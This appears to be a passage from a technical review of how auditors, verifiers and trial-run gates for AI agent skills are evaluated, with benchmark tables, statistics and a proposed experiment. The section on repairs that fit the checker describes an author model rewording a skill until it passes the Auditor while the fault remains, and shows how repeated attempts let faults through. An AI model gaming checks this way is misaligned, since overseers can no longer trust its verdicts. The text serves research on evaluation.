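| Copied value | Replace "find the column that holds the amounts" with "use column F" | A tax rate that comes with the conditions under which it applies |
| Unsupported claim | Add "never save the workbook, because saving deletes its charts" | A warning about an error that appears in a trace |
| Missing knowledge | Delete a helper script that the method needs | A method that an agent can carry out without a script |
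| Rule that is too broad | Remove the condition that limits a rule to one type of form | The same rule with its condition |
| Main action hard to find | Move the main command below a page of background | A skill with the command first and the background after it |

The clean cases matter as much as the faulty ones, because an auditor that rejected everything would catch every planted fault. The clean cases should include difficult examples, such as a public standard that happens to appear in the training data. For each type of fault, the researchers would report the share of faulty skills accepted and the share of clean skills rejected.

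*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* uses a small version of this design. Each of its 31 detectors correctly flagged one example with the fault and ignored a matching example without it. One pair is a reasonable test of a fixed rule, which always gives the same answer to the same text, but testing a language model requires many examples and repeated runs. To estimate a false acceptance rate of about 20% to within 10 percentage points, a study needs around 62 faulty skills. Testing each of SkillEvolver's nine checks separately would take about 560 faulty skills, plus the clean ones.

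The score should also depend on whether the auditor names the right fault. An auditor might reject a skill that is missing a script, but only because of a harmless filename. The verdict would count as correct, but the author would change the filename and the script would still be missing. *SkillSecurer* criticises one security benchmark for not marking where the malicious text is, since without that the benchmark can't confirm that a detector found it.

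Planted faults can differ from the ones authors make, so a good study would also include real faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested auditors on faults that experts had already confirmed in two scientific benchmarks. Using the same auditing skill, Claude Code exactly identified 10 of 12 faults in one benchmark and 14 of 24 in the other, while Codex identified 7 and 20. The ranking reversed between the two, so testing on only one set of faults could easily have favored the wrong auditor.

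Known faults can be used to measure an auditor's recall, but not to tell whether its other findings are false alarms. In a third benchmark, the same auditing skill produced 114 likely findings, which the paper calls preliminary because nobody had yet ruled on them publicly. Someone has to examine such findings before they count for or against the auditor.

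## Whether auditing improves the instructions that are accepted

Agents do much better with SkillEvolver's finished skills than with none, but Zhang and colleagues report no run without the Auditor, so their results can't show how much of the improvement comes from auditing. OpenSkill and CoEvoSkills do measure the effect of removing their verifiers, but those verifiers test outputs and never read the skill.

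### SkillEvolver's scores

Zhang and colleagues tested SkillEvolver on 83 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. An agent attempted the held-out version of each task five times, and the task's score was the share of runs that passed. The averages were as follows:

| Condition | Average score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 29.9% | – |
| Anthropic's skill-creator, adapted to run without people | 33.9% | $6.97 |
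| Human-written skill | 43.6% | – |
| SkillEvolver, one cycle | 48.2% | $3.64 |
| SkillEvolver, two cycles | 56.9% | $3.92 |

The second cycle added 8.7 points. The paper gives two conflicting accounts of whether the one-cycle version includes an audit. Under either account, the second cycle also adds four new runs and another edit, so the comparison can't isolate the Auditor's effect.

The adapted skill-creator also has isolated verifiers: one session grades the results and another analyses the failures, and neither can read the skill. Its skills still scored only 4 points higher than using no skill, so isolated verifiers weren't enough to produce a large gain. This doesn't show that they are useless, because the adapted skill-creator differs from SkillEvolver in many other ways.

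The size of the second cycle's gain is uncertain. Chance variation in the five runs would alone give the difference a standard error of at most 3.5 points. Chance in how the skill was written adds to that error, because all five runs use the same skill. The paper also divides the 83 tasks into seven groups, and the group averages, weighted by size, are 56.0% after one cycle and 62.4% after two. These don't match the headline scores, perhaps because the breakdown leaves out tasks without measured runs. In one group of 20 tasks, the agent already did well without a skill, so SkillEvolver didn't run and there was nothing to audit.

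After the second cycle, the average fell in two of the groups, which had 13 tasks between them, from 57% to 47% in one and from 50% to 30% in the other. Zhang and colleagues also tried three tasks about speeding up code for graphics processors. Without a skill, the agents' code was on average 1.16 times as fast as a standard implementation. It was 1.54 times as fast after one cycle and 1.51 times after two.

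Zhang and colleagues wrote some of the Auditor's checks after seeing skills fail on SkillsBench tasks. If the reported scores come from the final Auditor, its checks were partly based on the tasks used to test it. If they come from an earlier version, they don't cover all nine checks. In either case, a fair test of the checks would need new tasks.

The paper doesn't state how much of the cost goes to the audit. The extra 28 cents for a second cycle seems low, since that cycle includes four runs averaging about 281,000 tokens each. Even if the runs accounted for all 28 cents, they would cost only 25 cents per million tokens. *OpenSkill* gives a list price of $15 per million input tokens for the same model, and discounts for repeated text may explain only part of the gap. Agents with a finished skill used 19% fewer tokens per run than agents without one, which could recover some of the cost.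 But the agents with a skill worked on the held-out tasks and those without one worked on the training tasks, so the saving may partly reflect easier tasks.

### What happens without the verifier

OpenSkill's developers tested its parts on SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning that includes puzzles such as identifying a spy. They ran the system with and without its verifier, and with and without the web research that supplies material for the skill:

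| | Without web research | With web research |
|---|---|---|
| Without verifier | 74.5% | 80.6% |
| With verifier | 80.8% | 82.7% |

The verifier added 6.3 points when the author relied on its own knowledge, but only 2.1 when the author also had web research. An agent with no skill scored 81.6%, and skills written without web research or the verifier made it worse. Adding the verifier alone undid most of that harm but did not raise the score above 81.6%. The full system beat the agent with no skill by only 1.1 points, and the paper gives no margin of error.

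The CoEvoSkills verifier made a much larger difference. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tested that system on 85 SkillsBench tasks, where human-written skills gave a pass rate of 53.5%. They then removed parts of the system, running each reduced version once:

| Version | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 71.1% |
| No verifier, but up to five pass-or-fail results from the hidden tests | 41.1% |
| Background documents only, with no skill | 42.4% |
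| No documents and no skill | 30.6% |

Without the verifier, the author's skills did no better than the background documents it started from. That 30-point drop is strong evidence that a checking session can improve skills, even allowing for the single runs. But the verifier gave the author detailed feedback, and the author could make up to 15 repairs in response, while the version without a verifier had at most five attempts to improve the skill. Zhang, Fan and colleagues didn't try having the author's own session write the tests, so the experiment measures the value of detailed feedback and extra repairs, not of a fresh session.

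The 71.1% also depends on the hidden tests. CoEvoSkills uses them during development to decide when to stop and which version to keep, and then uses the same tests to produce the final score. For 75 of the 85 tasks, or 88%, some version of the skill passed all the hidden tests during development. The lower pass rate in the later runs suggests that some of those passes were lucky. A skill that works half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five tries. A developer with no hidden tests would have to rely on the verifier alone to decide when a skill was finished, and might get worse results.

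### Why scores from different papers don't compare

It would be a mistake to rank the three systems by their SkillsBench scores, even though all three papers report results for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code:

| System | Tasks | No skill | Human-written skill | System's own skill | Developed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillEvolver | 83 | 29.9% | 43.6% | 56.9% | A different version of the test task |
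| OpenSkill | 84 | 25.5% | 44.5% | 43.6% | The test task, without its hidden tests |
| CoEvoSkills | 85 | 30.6% | 53.5% | 71.1% | The test task, with pass-or-fail results from its hidden tests |

The benchmark's human-written skills score almost ten points higher in one paper than in another. The papers used different sets of tasks, and their time limits and software may also have differed. Subtracting the score without a skill doesn't make the results comparable, because the gain from human-written skills still ranges from 13.7 to 22.9 points.

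The last column matters too, because OpenSkill and CoEvoSkills could tailor a skill to the exact task used to test it. The safest comparisons are between versions in the same paper that differ in only one part.

### How repairs can fit the checker

An author that keeps revising a skill until it passes may satisfy the Auditor without fixing the fault. Suppose the Auditor objects to "Leave out rows with status 9" because the code may change. The author adds "Confirm the code for cancelled orders first", but total.py still removes rows with status 9 whatever the agent finds. The skill may now pass because its text addresses the objection, but it will still give wrong totals for a company that uses another code.

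Repeated attempts weaken a gate even if the author learns nothing from the verdicts. If the gate accepts a faulty skill with probability f, and each verdict is independent, the chance that the fault gets through at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false acceptance rate of 20%, a fault that survives every revision has a 49% chance of being accepted within three attempts and a 67% chance within five. If the auditor always gave the same verdict on the same fault, the chance would not rise with repeated attempts unless the author's rewording hid the fault.

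OpenSkill's results on SocialMaze may be an example. The system scored 82.7% with a limit of three repair rounds, 79.9% with five, and 78.0% with ten, which is below the score of the agent with no skill. The paper attributes the drop to overfitting to the verifier's tests. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report whether the skills kept improving on those tests as the SocialMaze score fell. Another possible cause is that OpenSkill keeps the last version of a skill instead of the best one, so every extra round is another chance to damage it.

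SkillEvolver had a similar setback on a task to detect fraudulent invoices, where the score fell from 0.6 after one cycle to 0.4 after two. The first version of the skill already told agents to leave the purchase order number empty when an invoice had none. In the second cycle, the author returned to this rule and made it stricter, but didn't address a separate problem with how agents matched company names. They used a text comparison function that gave "Vendor 1" and "Vendor 11" a perfect match.

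Zhang and colleagues conclude that repair can go wrong when the author treats the most visible failure as the whole problem. Here the author was responding to the traces, so there is no sign that it was trying to satisfy the Auditor. The fall was also one run in five, which could easily be chance. But the Auditor could cause the same kind of error, because its list of violations also draws the author's attention to some faults and away from others.

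### Accepting a skill only after trial runs

A developer can also make acceptance depend on whether agents do better with the skill. The system in *SkillGen* runs the same tasks with and without each candidate skill and calculates

G = n₀₁ − n₁₀

where n₀₁ is the number of tasks that failed without the skill and passed with it, and n₁₀ is the number that passed without it and failed with it. The system picks the candidate with the highest G and rejects it if G is below a minimum, which is always at least 1. Across eight models and a range of benchmarks, 50 of 80 comparisons on held-out tasks showed an improvement, 25 showed no change and 5 got worse. When the system rejects a skill, the agent works without one, which counts as no change.

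*VeriSkill* (Jia, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a longer procedure for skills about proving that programs meet their specifications. The system first sets aside failures that no change to the skill could fix, such as those caused by the limits of the proof software. It tests each revision on the failures that prompted it and on other tasks that failed in the same way, and keeps revising until both sets improve or the budget runs out. The revised skill must then raise the pass rate on a separate validation set. Agents also mustn't change what the programs do, since that could make the proofs easier.

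VeriSkill raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate in the verification language Dafny from 14.0% without a skill to 57.3%. The pass rate fell to 36.0% when Jia and colleagues removed the cycle of testing and revising. That version still had the final validation gate, so the result doesn't show what the gate contributes.

The gate may let through many useless revisions, because the validation set for Dafny has only about 20 tasks and any increase in score is enough to pass. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task with either version of the skill, and the system runs each version once per task, the new version will score higher by chance 44% of the time. The earlier tests would stop some of these revisions before they reached the gate.

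*Verilog-Evolve* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes chip designs in the language Verilog. The system can publish a new skill immediately or hold it until it has been tested in trial runs. The paper reports that, on one group of design tasks, skills accepted after validation gave the best results of the options compared. For some of these tasks, the system also keeps a set of tests hidden while an agent repairs a design, then rejects the design if it passes only the visible tests. The hidden tests are used on designs, not skills, but skills could be tested the same way, with one set of tests to guide the author's repairs and another to determine whether the skill is accepted.

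Trial runs and reading find different faults:

| Fault | An auditor that reads the skill | Trial runs |
|---|---|---|
| Filename copied from the training task | Can find it without another task | Reveal it only if a trial uses another filename |
| Claim with no support | Can find it by checking the traces | Reveal it only if it changes the result |
| Missing helper script | May notice the gap | Reveal it if agents fail without the script |
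| Instruction that breaks tasks agents could already do | May think it looks reasonable | Reveal it if the trials include such a task |
| Skill that agents never open | Can't tell from the text | Reveal it in the traces |

Neither method would necessarily have caught the rule that failed on the court form, because it worked on the medical form.

Trial runs usually cost more than an audit. At the average length of SkillEvolver's second-cycle runs, testing one candidate on 20 tasks would use about 5.6 million tokens, while an audit takes a single session, though a long one if it reads four traces. Jia and colleagues spent about $15,000 on their whole evaluation, including the systems they compared with VeriSkill. A developer could use an audit to remove obvious faults and run trials only on skills that pass it, but would still need those trials to find out whether the accepted skills help.

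### A gate that only seemed to help

Trial runs can mislead if the same results are used both to choose a skill and to measure its benefit. By the eighth round of revision in *SkillGen*, the latest candidate scored on average 3.1 points lower than using no skill, while the best candidate so far scored 8.1 points higher. The system had picked that best candidate by its score on the same tasks, so part of the 8.1-point gain is luck. The paper's main results avoid this problem by using held-out tasks, where average gains ranged from 3.3 to 10.1 points across the eight models.

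Zhang and Long studied the same error in their November 2026 reanalysis of SkillsBench. They grouped 7,554 runs into 1,421 combinations of a task and an agent. Each combination had at most three runs with the skill and three without.

They tested rules for deciding when an agent should load a skill. The simplest was to load it only if the agent had passed less than 80% of the time without it. Two others used statistical models that also considered features such as the skill's size and how much its wording overlapped with the task. A fourth chose whichever condition had scored higher. Zhang and Long compared each rule with always loading the skill, in three ways:

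- They applied the rule to the recorded runs and scored it on those same runs.
- They shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" within each combination, so that the skill could have no effect, and repeated the calculation.
- They kept back one run from each condition, applied the rule to the others, and scored it on the runs they had kept back.

| Rule | Same runs | Shuffled labels | Held-out runs (95% interval) |
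|---|---|---|---|
| Load if the score without a skill is below 80% | +2.9 | +4.5 | +0.1 (−0.7 to +0.9) |
| Load if the model predicts a gain | +3.0 | +6.5 | 0.0 (−0.9 to +0.9) |
| Load if the model predicts a gain and a low risk of harm | +2.1 | +5.7 | −0.3 (−1.3 to +0.7) |
| Choose the condition that scored higher | +5.2 | +9.7 | −1.6 (−3.0 to −0.2) |

The first three rules appeared to gain 2 to 3 points, but the apparent gain was even larger when the labels were meaningless. None of the three gave a statistically significant improvement on held-out runs. Choosing the higher-scoring condition looked best on the recorded runs, but on new runs it was significantly worse than always loading the skill. This rule had left out many skills that tied in the earlier runs but turned out to help.

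The trap is easiest to see with a skill that has no effect. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without it. In three runs without the skill, the chance of three passes is

0.7³ = 0.34

When that happens, the 80% rule leaves the skill out and takes credit for a score of 100%. Otherwise it loads the skill, which scores 70% on average. The rule's expected score is therefore

0.34 × 100% + 0.66 × 70% ≈ 80%

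This result is 10 points better than always loading the skill, even though loading it makes no difference to how well the agent does. The rule left the skill out because of lucky runs, and those same runs were then counted as evidence that the rule was right. New runs without the skill would pass 70% of the time again.

Shuffling probably produced larger gains because most of the real skills help. With the real labels, leaving out a useful skill loses some of its benefit, which offsets part of the false gain. Shuffling the labels removes that benefit, so leaving out a skill no longer offsets the false gain.

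The same problem affects claims that a skill does harm. When Zhang and Long selected combinations in which the skill seemed to lower the score, the average loss was 56.2 points in the runs used for selection but 9.9 points in held-out runs. Across the 83 tasks with enough data, skills gave a significant gain on 26 and a significant loss on none. Small losses could still have gone unnoticed, because with three runs per condition and 18 agent configurations, a true loss on a task would have to be about 24 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Ten runs per condition would lower that to about 13 points.

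Zhang and Long tested rules based on scores and features of the files, not auditors that judge what the text says. An evaluation of SkillEvolver's Auditor could still have the same problem, because the Auditor sees whether each run passed. If it tended to reject skills after failed runs, the accepted skills would have better results on the runs it had seen, even if its reading of the text added nothing. SkillEvolver's published scores avoid this problem because they come from new runs on held-out tasks.

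### An experiment to isolate the audit

To measure the Auditor's effect, researchers could let SkillEvolver run until the author has edited the skill in the second cycle. They would then make three copies of that skill and treat each one differently:

- **No audit:** the author gets a general request to recheck the skill and may revise it once.
- **Audit in the same session:** the author applies the nine checks itself and then revises the skill once.
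- **Fresh audit:** a new session applies the same checks, and the author revises the skill once using its list of violations.

All three versions would start from the same text and traces, so luck in the earlier steps couldn't favour one of them. Comparing the fresh audit with no audit would measure the combined effect of the checks and the fresh session, while comparing it with the same-session audit would measure the effect of the fresh session alone. The version with no audit needs its own revision, because otherwise an audit might seem to help just because it gives the author another chance to edit.

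The researchers should also test the skills that the Auditor rejects. For each rejection, they would run some agents with the rejected text and others with the revision that replaced it. If both groups did equally well on held-out tasks, sending the skill back would not have improved it. They should also record which checks caused each rejection, because the gains from one check could hide the harm done by another that removes legitimate constants.

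Researchers would need to fix the wording of the checks in advance and use tasks that were not used to develop them. They should test each skill on several held-out tasks, including some from another setting, and should not use the results to choose between versions.

The experiment would have to be larger than SkillEvolver's evaluation. Suppose the difference between two versions varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. With 83 tasks, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 9 points, which is roughly the whole gain from SkillEvolver's second cycle. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 280 tasks. At $3.92 per task for each version, the 280 tasks would cost about $3,300, not counting extra runs for rejected skills and additional held-out tasks.
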